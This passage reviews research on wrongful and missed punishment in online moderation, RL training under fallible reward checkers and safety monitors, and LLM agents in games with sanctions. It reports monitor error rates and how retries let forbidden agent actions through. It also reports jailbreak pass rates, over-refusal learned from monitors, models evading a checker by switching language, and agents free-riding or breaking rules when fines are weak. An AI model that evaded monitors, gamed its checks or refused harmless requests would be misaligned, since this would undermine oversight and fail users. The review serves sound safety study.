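The flags also changed who was punished. Just below the "likely damaging" threshold, editors reverted 33.5 per cent of edits by people without accounts and 15.5 per cent of edits by account holders. Just above it, they reverted 50.2 and 44.5 per cent. Without a flag, editors apparently relied on a contributor's status, which produces systematic errors. But flags did not always narrow such gaps. At the lowest threshold, they raised the revert rate from 5.6 to 18.1 per cent for account holders without a profile page, but only from 4.0 to 7.4 per cent for those with one.

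### Deleted comments on Facebook

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) measured both compliance and participation, using a fuzzy design on 412 million Facebook comments that American adults wrote in the summer of 2022. A classifier scored the comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments from the default view if they scored above one threshold. If they scored above a higher threshold, it deleted them and warned the commenter, and it also barred commenters with a recent violation from posting for a day.

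The table shows how a deletion affected authors without a recent violation. Each figure is the total change per person since the deletion, with its 95 per cent interval. A violation in the table is a later comment that Facebook hid or deleted.

| Days since deletion | Change in comments and posts | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| 14 | −5.7 (−9.3 to −2.2) | −0.14 (−0.20 to −0.09) |
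| 21 | −4.0 (−9.4 to 1.5) | −0.20 (−0.27 to −0.12) |
| 28 | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) |

Authors just below the deletion threshold averaged about 13 comments and 0.23 violations in the first week. Deletion therefore cut commenting by about a third and violations by about half. The drop in commenting alone would account for roughly two-thirds of the fall in violations, because people who comment less have fewer chances to break the rules. Violations per comment fell by only about a quarter.

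After four weeks, the drop in comments was no longer clear, but the reduction in violations remained. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting. Violations fell by a similar amount among commenters with a recent violation, while hiding a comment without deleting it had no measurable effect on anyone. Comments just below the deletion threshold were usually hidden, so the study estimates the additional effect of deletion and a warning compared with hiding alone.

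The compliance figures depend on Facebook's own enforcement, so an author counts as having improved if they leave or learn to phrase threats so that the classifier misses them.

The study doesn't identify which deletions were mistaken, so its results average the reactions to correct and wrongful punishment. Suppose one deletion in ten was wrongful and every author affected left for good. At 13 comments a week, this would reduce the four-week average by about five comments per author, which is well within the interval in the table. The results therefore don't rule out that wrongful punishment drove away every author who received it. To measure its effect, researchers would have to review comments on both sides of the threshold and repeat the comparison for those that broke no rule.

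### Bots and human moderators on Reddit

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, examined 11.8 million messages explaining removals on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. They estimated how likely each person was to cut back sharply on posting afterwards, and how likely to keep having posts removed. People counted as compliant only if they did neither, so someone who left didn't count as having complied.

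People were less likely to withdraw and more likely to comply after a removal by a bot than after one by a human. The average probability of withdrawal was 7.2 percentage points lower than for moderators using personal accounts and 8.5 points lower than for shared moderator accounts. Compliance was 4.5 points higher than for personal accounts and 7.8 points higher than for shared accounts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's decision less personally.

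On Wikipedia, reverts made with software were associated with more departures rather than fewer. The difference may be partly because Reddit's bots mostly handle other kinds of cases. About 55 per cent of their messages concerned the account itself, such as its being too new or having too few points from other users, compared with 15 per cent of messages from personal accounts. Someone with a new account can often solve the problem by waiting. The mix of categories doesn't fully explain the bots' advantage, because it held within every category of violation and was larger for harmful content than for formatting errors. But bots may still get the clearer cases within each category, and nobody assigned cases to bots or humans at random.

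Software can also intervene before someone breaks a rule. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) reports a field experiment in which Reddit users saw the relevant rules while writing a post. Removals by Reddit's AutoModerator fell by 34.9 per cent, and people started 5.7 per cent fewer posts. But among users who submitted a post, human moderators removed posts 17.7 per cent more often, perhaps because some posts that AutoModerator would have stopped now reached them. A fall in automated removals can therefore overstate the gain in compliance.

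Some interventions seem too mild to drive people away. After Wikimedia changed the software that asks editors to add a reference, the request appeared in 46.4 per cent more editing sessions, but the share of edits that people completed did not change significantly. The evidence is a before-and-after comparison, and editors could decline the request, unlike a revert.

### Do the two errors work through different routes?

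Wrongful punishment might harm cooperation mainly by making people leave, and missed punishment by letting others copy the violations they see. The first idea fits the theoretical result that wrongful punishment can keep even people who follow the rules out of an activity. The field studies show that enforcement often reduces participation, at least for a while, but they don't show that wrongful enforcement reduces it more than correct enforcement.

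Some results point the other way. On Wikipedia, being reverted was associated with 49 per cent lower odds of staying among all newcomers, including vandals, and 39 per cent lower odds among desirable newcomers, though the difference is within the margin of error. On Reddit, users were most likely to withdraw after removals for harmful or illegal content (an average probability of 14.5 per cent) and least likely after removals for formatting errors (8.1 per cent). Neither comparison is decisive, because harmful content is harder to judge and moderators may make more mistakes with it.

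Successful appeals could help identify wrongful punishment. But people who appeal usually want to stay, so a study based on appeals would miss many of those who left. Leaving a community also doesn't always end the punished behaviour. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) cites research that found bans and restrictions on Reddit may have moved it elsewhere.

There is better evidence that missed punishment spreads bad behaviour. In Facebook threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting a comment reduced later violations by other participants by about 0.9 per thread. Others could not see that a comment had been deleted, so the effect must have come from the comment's absence, not from seeing somebody punished. Had the comment stayed up, others might have imitated it or replied angrily, as they might to a threat. They also wrote about seven fewer comments, which explains part of the fall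 in violations. Deletion had no measurable effect in longer threads.

A randomised experiment gives more direct support. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (ProMarket, 2025), written by one of the researchers, gives the number of users as 742. People who saw less toxic content wrote less of it themselves. They also spent less time on the sites, so toxic content apparently kept the average user there longer, though some people may still have left because they were targets. Toxic content also includes rudeness that the sites allow, so hiding it isn't the same as correcting missed punishment.

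Seeing one violation may not be enough to make people copy it. Kim and Tsvetkova (2020), in *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization*, studied more than a million matches of an online shooting game. Players appeared to take up cheating only if they had seen others cheat more than once and had also been killed by cheaters more than once. If that pattern holds elsewhere, missed punishment does little harm while violations are rare, but much more harm once people encounter them repeatedly.

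## AI models trained on the verdicts of a fallible monitor

When a moderator removes people's comments or edits, they can complain or leave instead of changing what they write, but a model in training can only change its outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many outputs, an automated judge rewards or penalizes each one, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded outputs more likely and penalized ones less likely. After thousands of these adjustments, the model tends to produce whatever the judge rewards, including anything it rewards by mistake.

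### The same factor as in deterrence

Suppose a monitor imposes a penalty *f* on every output it flags. It flags a good output with probability *a*, so good outputs lose *af* on average. It flags a bad one with probability 1 − *b*, so bad outputs lose (1 − *b*)*f*. If the errors strike at random, the average penalty for a bad output exceeds that for a good one by

(1 − *b*)*f* − *af* = *f*(1 − *a* − *b*).

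This gap is the penalty multiplied by *J*, as in Png's condition for deterring people, so a percentage point of either error again narrows it by the same amount. If *a* + *b* exceeds 1, the gap is negative and training pushes the model towards bad outputs. This happens even if the model has no information about the odds, because the average penalties approach these values over thousands of outputs.

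Png's condition also includes the gain from breaking the rule. In training, the equivalent of that gain is any extra reward a bad output earns on other grounds, for example because users find it helpful. If that extra reward is 5 and the penalty is 10, *J* has to exceed 0.5 before training favours good outputs. When the judge's verdict is the only reward, any *J* above zero is enough. Most of the experiments use only the judge's verdict, so they probably understate the danger of errors for a safety monitor whose penalties compete with other rewards.

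*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same factor for a program that checks answers and gives a reward of 1 to those it accepts. A right answer earns 1 − *a* on average and a wrong one earns *b*, so the difference is 1 − *a* − *b*.

### A reversal of names

Researchers run these experiments mostly on maths and programming, where a program can check an answer against a key or run the code. Here a "positive" is an answer that the checker accepts, so a "false positive" is a wrong answer that it accepts (a missed punishment) and a "false negative" is a right answer that it rejects (a wrongful punishment). For a safety monitor, a "positive" is usually an output that it flags, so the two terms swap meanings. A checker that avoids false positives accepts fewer wrong answers, while a safety monitor that avoids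 them flags fewer harmless outputs. In the error rates below, *a* and *b* keep their earlier meanings, whatever the original papers call them.

### Experiments with random errors

Researchers can measure the effect of errors by randomly reversing some of an accurate checker's verdicts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rate or Fate?* while training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, to write Python programs. They trained it on about 10,000 problems, then used an accurate checker to test it on 594 others. Before training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of the test problems at the first attempt. The scores after training are averages over five runs.

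| *a* | *b* | *J* | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0 | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Lower values of *J* gave lower scores, as the theory predicts. When *J* was zero, the model learned almost nothing, and when *J* was just below zero, it lost nearly all its initial ability.

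In the two rows with a *J* of 0.3, the model gained 3.2 percentage points when the checker only rejected right answers and 1.8 points when it only accepted wrong ones, so missed punishment did more harm. The difference is about eight of the 594 test problems.

Rad and colleagues also predict that random errors slow training without changing the final level it reaches, provided *J* is positive. Their runs stopped after 1,410 adjustments, too early to confirm this. Many developers also penalise a model for drifting far from its original behaviour. With such a penalty, the theory predicts that errors also lower the final level, but the experiment did not include one.

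A second experiment gave mixed results. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers. One was a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and the other was OLMo3-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI. The models gave 20.6 and 16.2 per cent correct answers before training, and these percentages afterwards:

| Random errors during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
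|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| *a* = 20% | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| *b* = 20% | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| *a* = 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| *b* = 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |

At 50 per cent, missed punishment lowered Qwen's score by about two points more than wrongful punishment did, but wrongful punishment lowered OLMo's score by more than seven points more than missed punishment did. Scores varied somewhat when Egashira and colleagues repeated their main runs, so the smaller difference could be due to chance. The larger one is evidence against any general rule that missed punishment is worse.

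### Why the errors can be unequal

The way these training programs use rewards may be part of the explanation. In a common method, the model answers the same question several times. The program then normalises each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. The subtraction affects both errors alike, but the division magnifies the gap between right and wrong answers when the rewards vary little, and the two errors affect that variation differently.

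If the model in Rad and colleagues' experiment solves every training problem with a probability of 12.8 per cent, the effect of the checker's errors can be calculated. If its only error is to reject 70 per cent of right answers, it rewards about 4 per cent of all answers, and the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.19. If its only error is to accept 70 per cent of wrong answers, it rewards about 74 per cent of all answers, and the standard deviation is 0.44. The gap in average reward between right and wrong answers is 0.3 in both cases, but dividing it by the standard deviation gives 1.56 in the first case and 0.68 in the second. When successes are rare, the rewards are also more informative under wrongful punishment, because every rewarded answer is right, compared with 17 per cent under missed punishment in this example.

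Wrongful punishment has a smaller advantage than these figures suggest, because the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. Rad and colleagues used groups of eight. Under wrongful punishment, about 73 per cent of these groups would contain no rewarded answer, while under missed punishment about 9 per cent would have identical rewards. After allowing for this, the average push towards right answers is still about a quarter stronger under wrongful punishment than under missed punishment.

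The advantage reverses when successes are common. If the model solves 87.2 per cent of problems, the two standard deviations swap values, and wrongful punishment weakens the signal more. Rad and colleagues explain their result differently, citing their finding that the share of wrong answers eventually falls faster when *a* is zero than when it is positive. By that reasoning, the run with missed punishment should have done better, but it did worse. The finding applies to a model that already succeeds almost every time, and their model still failed on more than four-fifths of the problems.

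The models in the arithmetic experiment went from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, so which kind of error did more damage may have changed during training. That could explain why the final comparison gave opposite results for Qwen and OLMo, though nobody has tested it.

The two kinds of error can also be equally harmful because of how an experiment applies them. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) applied errors to all of a model's answers to a problem at once. If the checker rejects every right answer, all the answers get the same low reward, and if it accepts every wrong answer, they all get the same high reward. Either way the model learns nothing from that problem, so swapping *a* and *b* makes no difference, however often the model succeeds. This is not quite exact, because the errors did not affect a small penalty for badly formatted answers.

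Plesner and colleagues used equal rates of both errors in their main experiment. Qwen3 8B, trained on 374 short Python problems, scored within one percentage point of its error-free result when they reversed the verdicts for up to 20 per cent of the groups, and about two points lower at 30 per cent. The uncertainty at 20 per cent runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. When they reversed 10 per cent of verdicts answer by answer instead of group by group, the best score averaged 86.4 per cent, compared with 89.1 per cent for group errors at the same rate. The 86.4 per cent figure comes from only two runs, but it suggests that *a* and *b* alone do not determine the damage, even when the errors are random.

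#### Judges with errors of their own

Real judges do not make both errors equally often. Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and find that programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers, while language models used as judges tend to accept wrong ones. On 500 maths problems, for example, one rule-based checker had a false-rejection rate (*a*) of 10.4 per cent and a false-acceptance rate (*b*) of zero, while a language-model judge had an *a* of 16.2 per cent and a *b* of 33.6 per cent.

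Cai and colleagues found that four models all learned less from a language-model judge's verdicts than from a rule-based checker's. The simple theory predicts this result even if missed and wrongful punishment are equally harmful, because in the example above *J* is about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge. The result therefore doesn't show that missed punishment is more harmful.

These results may also not generalise far, because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. One Qwen model improved by 21.4 percentage points on a maths test after training on entirely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points after training on correct ones. Random rewards have a *J* of zero, so the model should have learned nothing from them. It may have seen the test problems before, or training may have strengthened a useful behaviour it already had. Another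 Qwen model scored 72.0 per cent with 40 per cent of rewards reversed and 75.9 per cent with none reversed. In the same set of experiments, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B lost its ability altogether with 30 per cent reversed, although *J* was still 0.4. The arithmetic experiment avoids the problem of familiar test questions because its questions were newly generated.

### Errors that recur on the same kind of output

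Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 10 per cent of a chatbot's harmless answers, so *a* is 10 per cent. The errors might be random, or the monitor might flag every harmless answer about medicine doses, with those answers making up 10 per cent of the harmless total. If the penalty for a flag is 10, random errors reduce the reward for every kind of harmless answer by 1 on average, so training doesn't favour one kind over another. Systematic errors reduce the reward for each answer about doses by 10 and don't affect the others, so training teaches the model to stop giving answers about doses.

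Once the model stops producing the answers that the monitor misjudges, the measured value of *a* falls towards zero. A developer who tracks only the error rate may think the monitor has improved, when the model has lost a useful ability.

Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this with an extreme checker that rejected every answer written in English. At first the checker rejected almost all right answers, but its error rate soon fell because the Qwen model learned to do its arithmetic in Chinese. Training was slower but still worked. In a milder version, the checker rejected right answers that contained a common piece of mathematical formatting. Qwen ended with 85.2 per cent correct, almost the same as with an error-free checker, because it could write its answers without that formatting.

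These models lost little because they had an equally good alternative. But when a checker rejects every answer on a subject, the model has no alternative and can't learn that subject.

Many errors by real monitors are systematic. *TinyV* (2025) traces most wrongful rejections by rule-based maths checkers to ordinary words in the model's answer or the answer key. Gupta and Joshi report that correcting these rejections raised a model's average score from 51.8 to 54.5 per cent.

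Cai and colleagues tested errors that depended on an answer's format. In their test, *b* was always 20 per cent, while *a* was 5 per cent for some formats and 45 per cent for others. *J* was therefore at least 0.35 for every format, but training lowered the average score of a small Qwen maths model from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent. They did not test random errors at the same average rates, so the pattern of errors may not explain the whole loss. The loss still shows that a positive *J* doesn't guarantee improvement.

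Developers who know the error rates can correct for them. One of Cai and colleagues' methods subtracts *b* from each reward and divides by *J*, so that right answers again earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0. Another needs only an estimate of *a*. With these corrections, the model in the format experiment reached 31.2 and 31.9 per cent. But the second method failed in another experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, where the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes. A correction based on average error rates does not show which kinds of answer the checker gets wrong.

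When a monitor consistently misses one kind of violation, that violation goes unpenalised, so training may make it more common. However, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports no such increase in three families of models trained with tests that accepted some wrong programs.

### Excessive refusal

A chatbot can avoid a monitor's penalties by declining to answer. Suppose a helpful answer to a harmless request earns a reward of 2, a flag subtracts 10, and a refusal earns nothing. If the monitor flags a random 10 per cent of harmless answers, the average penalty is 1, so answering still earns 1 on average, which is more than refusing. If the monitor instead flags every harmless answer about medicine doses and no others, those answers earn −8 and the rest earn 2. The chatbot should then learn to refuse questions about doses and answer everything else.

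Random errors can also cause refusal if the penalty is large enough. A developer might raise the penalty from 10 to 30 to make up for missed violations. With *a* still at 10 per cent, wrongful flags would then reduce the reward for a harmless answer by 3 on average, so answering would be worth −1 and the model would do best to refuse everything. Missed punishment doesn't have this effect, because it makes answering more attractive. The two errors stop being equivalent once there is a way to opt out, as with people who give up an activity because they might be wrongly fined.

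Models learn to refuse too much. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that training a model to resist malicious requests often makes it less helpful with harmless ones. Training models to reason about the user's intent before answering has only partly solved the problem. These methods typically give a single reward based on whether the whole response is safe. Refusing a harmless question counts as safe, so the reward doesn't discourage it.

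Some of this refusal follows the pattern that systematic wrongful punishment would produce. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds that models refuse harmless requests that resemble cues in the harmful examples used for safety training. For instance, a model trained to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions may learn to associate refusal with asking for instructions, which is in itself harmless.

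Excessive refusal can also arise without any mistaken verdicts. A model that is correctly penalised for answering dangerous questions may start refusing harmless ones that look similar. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes excessive refusal to this kind of resemblance, which models learn before safety training begins. These studies show that excessive refusal is learned, but not how much of it comes from wrongful punishment, because none of them varied a monitor's error rate while keeping the rest of the training the same.

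The remedies also fit both explanations. The method in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* extracts the misleading cues from harmful examples and builds harmless training requests around them. In a test on Llama 2, this led to far fewer refusals of harmless requests than adding general harmless examples did. *FalseReject* (2025) reports that training on its own collection of examples also made models without step-by-step reasoning refuse less. Such examples would correct a model that had learned from wrongful flags as well as one that had generalized too broadly from accurate flags.

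## Deployed AI agents and their users under a fallible monitor

A block can affect a deployed agent's later behaviour only through the message the agent receives about the block. The agent loses that message when the session ends unless someone stores it.

### Prevention and deterrence

Prevention stops an act, while deterrence makes later attempts less likely. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposed set of rules for knowledge bases that AI agents edit together, similarly separates containment from deterrence. Some of these agents keep no memory between sessions, so the proposal doesn't rely on deterrence alone. It suspends an agent's privileges to limit the damage and notifies the agent's operator, who can pause the agent and fix the fault. A sanction may influence the operator even if the agent doesn't remember it.

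*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists possible substitutes for a fine. An agent that is still learning can receive a negative reward. For a language-model agent, the system can reject an output, require a new one under stricter constraints, or cut off access to tools, shared memory or other agents. Most of these measures restrict what the agent can do, so they would reduce violations even if the agent never changed its behaviour in response.

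The two errors have different relative costs when a monitor only prevents. Let *r* be the base rate, *H* the harm from a violation and *C* the cost of a wrongful block. The monitor's average benefit per action is

*r*(1 − *b*)*H* − (1 − *r*)*aC*.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the monitor wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions (*a*) and misses 17 per cent of violations (*b*). If one action in a thousand breaks the rule, then for every 1,000 actions the monitor stops an average of 0.83 violations and wrongly blocks about four harmless actions. It is worth using if a violation does at least five times as much harm as a wrongful block.

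If a violation does 100 times as much harm, an extra percentage point of *a* does ten times as much damage as an extra point of *b*, because harmless actions are far more common. If one action in a hundred is a violation, the two do about the same damage. Png's result that both errors weaken deterrence equally holds at any base rate. For prevention, the errors do equal damage only when *rH* equals (1 − *r*)*C*.

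Retries also change the balance between the two kinds of error. Auto mode hands control to the user after three refusals in a row, so an agent can try the same action three times. If the classifier's errors were random, a harmless action would almost never be refused all three times, but a forbidden one would get through in 43 per cent of cases. The Utrecht rule that required three players to agree on a punishment had a similar effect on the two error rates. Real classifiers tend to repeat their mistakes, so retries probably change both rates less than this calculation implies.

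#### Adapting within a task

A fixed model can still react to events during a task. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a repeated game in which one agent's opponent was made to stop cooperating for a round. The agent retaliated by raising its number from the cooperative level of 3.75 to 5, then returned to 3.75 when the opponent relented in the next round. This is only one demonstration, and the agent was responding to a rival, not a monitor.

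Information in a prompt can also mislead agents. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had groups of four language models play a public goods game with punishment. Some groups first played simpler games, and another model then wrote them strategic advice based on the results. These groups earned an average of 153.6 tokens in the final game, compared with 211.7 for groups that had played no earlier games. Groups that played the same earlier games but received only neutral advice earned 251.1. Many agents had concluded from the strategic advice that others would betray them, even though cooperation was more worthwhile in the final game.

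A message about a wrongful block could mislead an agent in the same way. An agent told only that the monitor stopped a command may avoid similar harmless commands for the rest of the session. Including a clear reason for the block might limit this.

### Error rates of working monitors

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check users' requests to a chatbot and its answers, and stop exchanges that would give dangerous help. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of ordinary user traffic. They let through 4.4 per cent of 10,000 artificial attempts to get around the model's safeguards, compared with 86 per cent without the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the successor system refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic.

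Neither traffic figure is exactly *a*, because the denominator includes harmful requests. These make up a small share of ordinary traffic, so the difference should be slight. The 4.4 per cent figure is less useful as an estimate of *b*, because it was measured only on deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards. The classifiers may catch more of the plainly worded harmful requests that most people would write.

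Auto mode's error rates are per action, and one session can contain many actions. If each action had a 0.4 per cent chance of being wrongly blocked and the errors were independent, about a third of sessions with 100 checked actions would include at least one wrongful block. Someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day to a chatbot that wrongly refuses one in 2,000 would be refused about once every 100 days. But systematic errors would concentrate these refusals on certain people, such as biologists whose ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones.

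The harm from a mistake also depends on what happens next, so two monitors with the same *a* can cause very different amounts of frustration. If a chatbot refuses a harmless question, the user has to reword it or go without an answer. In auto mode, the agent gets a reason for the block and looks for another way to do the job, so the user may notice only a delay. A developer could also pass flagged requests to a less capable model, which would give the user a worse answer instead of none.

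### Agents in games with punishment

To test whether language models respond to punishment, researchers have had them play the public goods games that economists use with people. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Four copies of the same model played ten rounds. Each copy had 20 tokens per round, and every token put in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player. In some games, players then saw what the others had given and could pay one token to take three from another player.

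In comparable experiments with people, this option raised contributions in the final round from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. With the models, contributions fell slightly at every size:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
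| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

The last column shows whether players who gave more also received more punishment. They did at three model sizes, but not at 0.5 or 3 billion parameters. The largest model punished low contributors more. Smaller models therefore did not consistently punish the wrong players.

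Punishing generous players gives them a reason to contribute less, but that can't explain all of the declines. Contributions fell most with the 3-billion-parameter model, where punishment had almost no connection with how much players contributed. They also fell slightly with the largest model, which mostly punished the right players.

The wording of the penalty also mattered. The table shows results for prompts that called it a "deduction". When the prompt called it a "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model gave 16.03 tokens, more than it gave without punishment. The 14-billion-parameter model gave 10.70 tokens when the prompt used the word "punishment" but only 5.92 when it referred to "points". That gap is about twice the largest fall in the table, so the evidence that punishment itself reduces cooperation is weak. Teo also warns that the software counted unreadable replies as decisions not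 to punish.

A more robust result is that these models hardly adjusted as the game went on. Without punishment, people's contributions fell by about 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose. An agent that doesn't adjust to earlier rounds is unlikely to learn from a penalty. But Qwen 2.5 is an old model family, and newer models may behave differently.

#### Agents that prefer rewards

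In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents chose in each of 15 rounds between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, agents could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away.

| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Rounds spent in the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
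| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.07 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The last two models, which reason at length before they answer, both gave less than the two conventional models. OpenAI's o1-mini often wrote that keeping its tokens would earn it more. Llama gave about as much as people did but hardly ever punished anyone, so frequent punishment wasn't necessary for cooperation, though the possibility of punishment may still have mattered.

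The experiment doesn't show what effect sanctions had, because the agents chose which group to join. Agents already inclined to cooperate may have been more willing to accept sanctions. The agents also rarely punished, so a free rider had little to fear even though everyone could see what each player had given.

#### A manager who can punish

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) made one agent in each group of five a manager with the power to reward and punish the others. They counted any positive contribution as cooperation. Grok 3 cooperated 16 per cent of the time without a manager and 100 per cent with one. Qwen Plus's rate rose from zero to between 56 and 76 per cent, depending on how the group chose its manager.

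But the groups with managers could also exchange messages, and messages alone raised cooperation to 95 per cent for Grok and 62 per cent for Qwen, so messaging may account for most of the improvement. The results also varied a great deal between runs. Without a manager or messages, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96 per cent of the time in one experiment and 55.5 per cent in another. Seyedin and colleagues ran each condition only five times and report no measure of uncertainty.

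Their mixed groups provide a better comparison, because agents could exchange messages whether or not they had a manager. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in groups that included Qwen, but by only half a point in the group that did not. This suggests a manager can help when a group contains an unreliable member. But the manager could also give rewards, so punishment may not have caused the difference.

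#### When punishment works because the prompt says so

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with punishment. Eight Llama 3 agents repeatedly shared restaurant bills and could each order a cheap or an expensive meal. The strategy of ordering expensive meals until punished disappeared when the prompt stated that a penalty would cost the punished agent three or six times as much as the punisher, but it took over when the prompt didn't state the size of the penalty.

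However, each agent's prompt specified its strategy. Agents that started with expensive meals had instructions to cooperate after a punishment, and a formula decided when agents copied a more successful strategy. The six simulations therefore show that the model could follow these instructions, but not that punishment would deter an agent without them.

Punishment can also raise contributions while leaving the group worse off. In the games by Madmoun and Lahlou, letting agents send a one-word message increased contributions from 48 to 71 per cent of their tokens but cut average earnings from 184.4 to 127.5. Agents who signalled that they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the researchers raised the return on contributions, messages led to full cooperation and raised earnings from 457.9 to 480.0.

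In all these games, agents had accurate information when they decided whom to punish. Some agents still punished cooperators, but the researchers didn't introduce false reports or mistaken fines. No experiment with language-model agents appears to have varied wrongful and missed punishment separately.

### Do agents respond to the odds?

Png's condition can apply within a task only if an agent complies more often when breaking the rule is more likely to bring a penalty. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, come closest to testing this. They had 12 language models choose a supplier of printer toner. An environmental regulation favoured certified suppliers, but the cheapest of these charged $5,200, which was $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one.

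Some prompts did not mention enforcement. Others described an unlikely audit with a fine of $2,400, a possible audit with a fine of $4,800, or a likely audit with a fine of $7,200. Complying cost an extra $2,400, so an agent that only minimized its average spending would break the rule when a $2,400 fine was unlikely. With the $7,200 fine, it should comply as long as the chance of being fined was more than one in three.

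| Model | Complied with a firm rule, no fine mentioned | Complied with a firm rule and a small, unlikely fine |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% |

A weak threat made some models less likely to comply than no threat. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. Gemini again complied every time when the fine was large and likely. But five of the 12 models always obeyed the firm rule under both conditions in the table.

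When the prompt described the regulation without saying that purchases had to comply, the small fine reduced Grok's compliance from 60 to 8 per cent. The wording of a rule can determine whether a weak penalty affects compliance. Each figure comes from at most 25 attempts, so small differences are uncertain.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of missed punishment, because the audit became more likely as the fine increased. It also has no wrongful punishment, since an agent that chose a certified supplier could not be fined.

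In other conditions, the models were told what had happened to another company's agent. When the potential fine was small, learning that the other company had been fined raised Grok's compliance from 8 to 92 per cent. Learning that the other company had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance in only two models, by 41 percentage points for Nemotron 3 Super and 28 for Grok. This is some evidence that a visible missed punishment can weaken compliance. A matching test of wrongful punishment would tell the agent that a company had paid a fine despite buying from a certified supplier.

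#### Habits that survive a change in incentives

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found much less response to incentives. Each of six players started with 40 units and could put up to four into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool held fewer than 120 units at the end, a catastrophe could destroy everyone's savings. The group did best by contributing nothing when the chance of catastrophe was below 50 per cent, and by just reaching 120 units when it was higher.

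Four of the five models gave roughly an equal share of the target at every risk above zero. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, even though this could only lose them money. In separate questions, several models correctly identified which strategy would earn more, but they seem not to have applied these answers in the game, where they still contributed about the same amount.

Telling the models that only their own earnings mattered reduced most contributions at zero risk. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna changed from giving little at low risk to giving its share at high risk. The threat in this game applied to the whole group, so agents might respond differently to individual fines. But if an agent ignores the odds, changes in *a* and *b* will have equally little effect on it. Finding no difference between the errors would then not be evidence for or against the theory.

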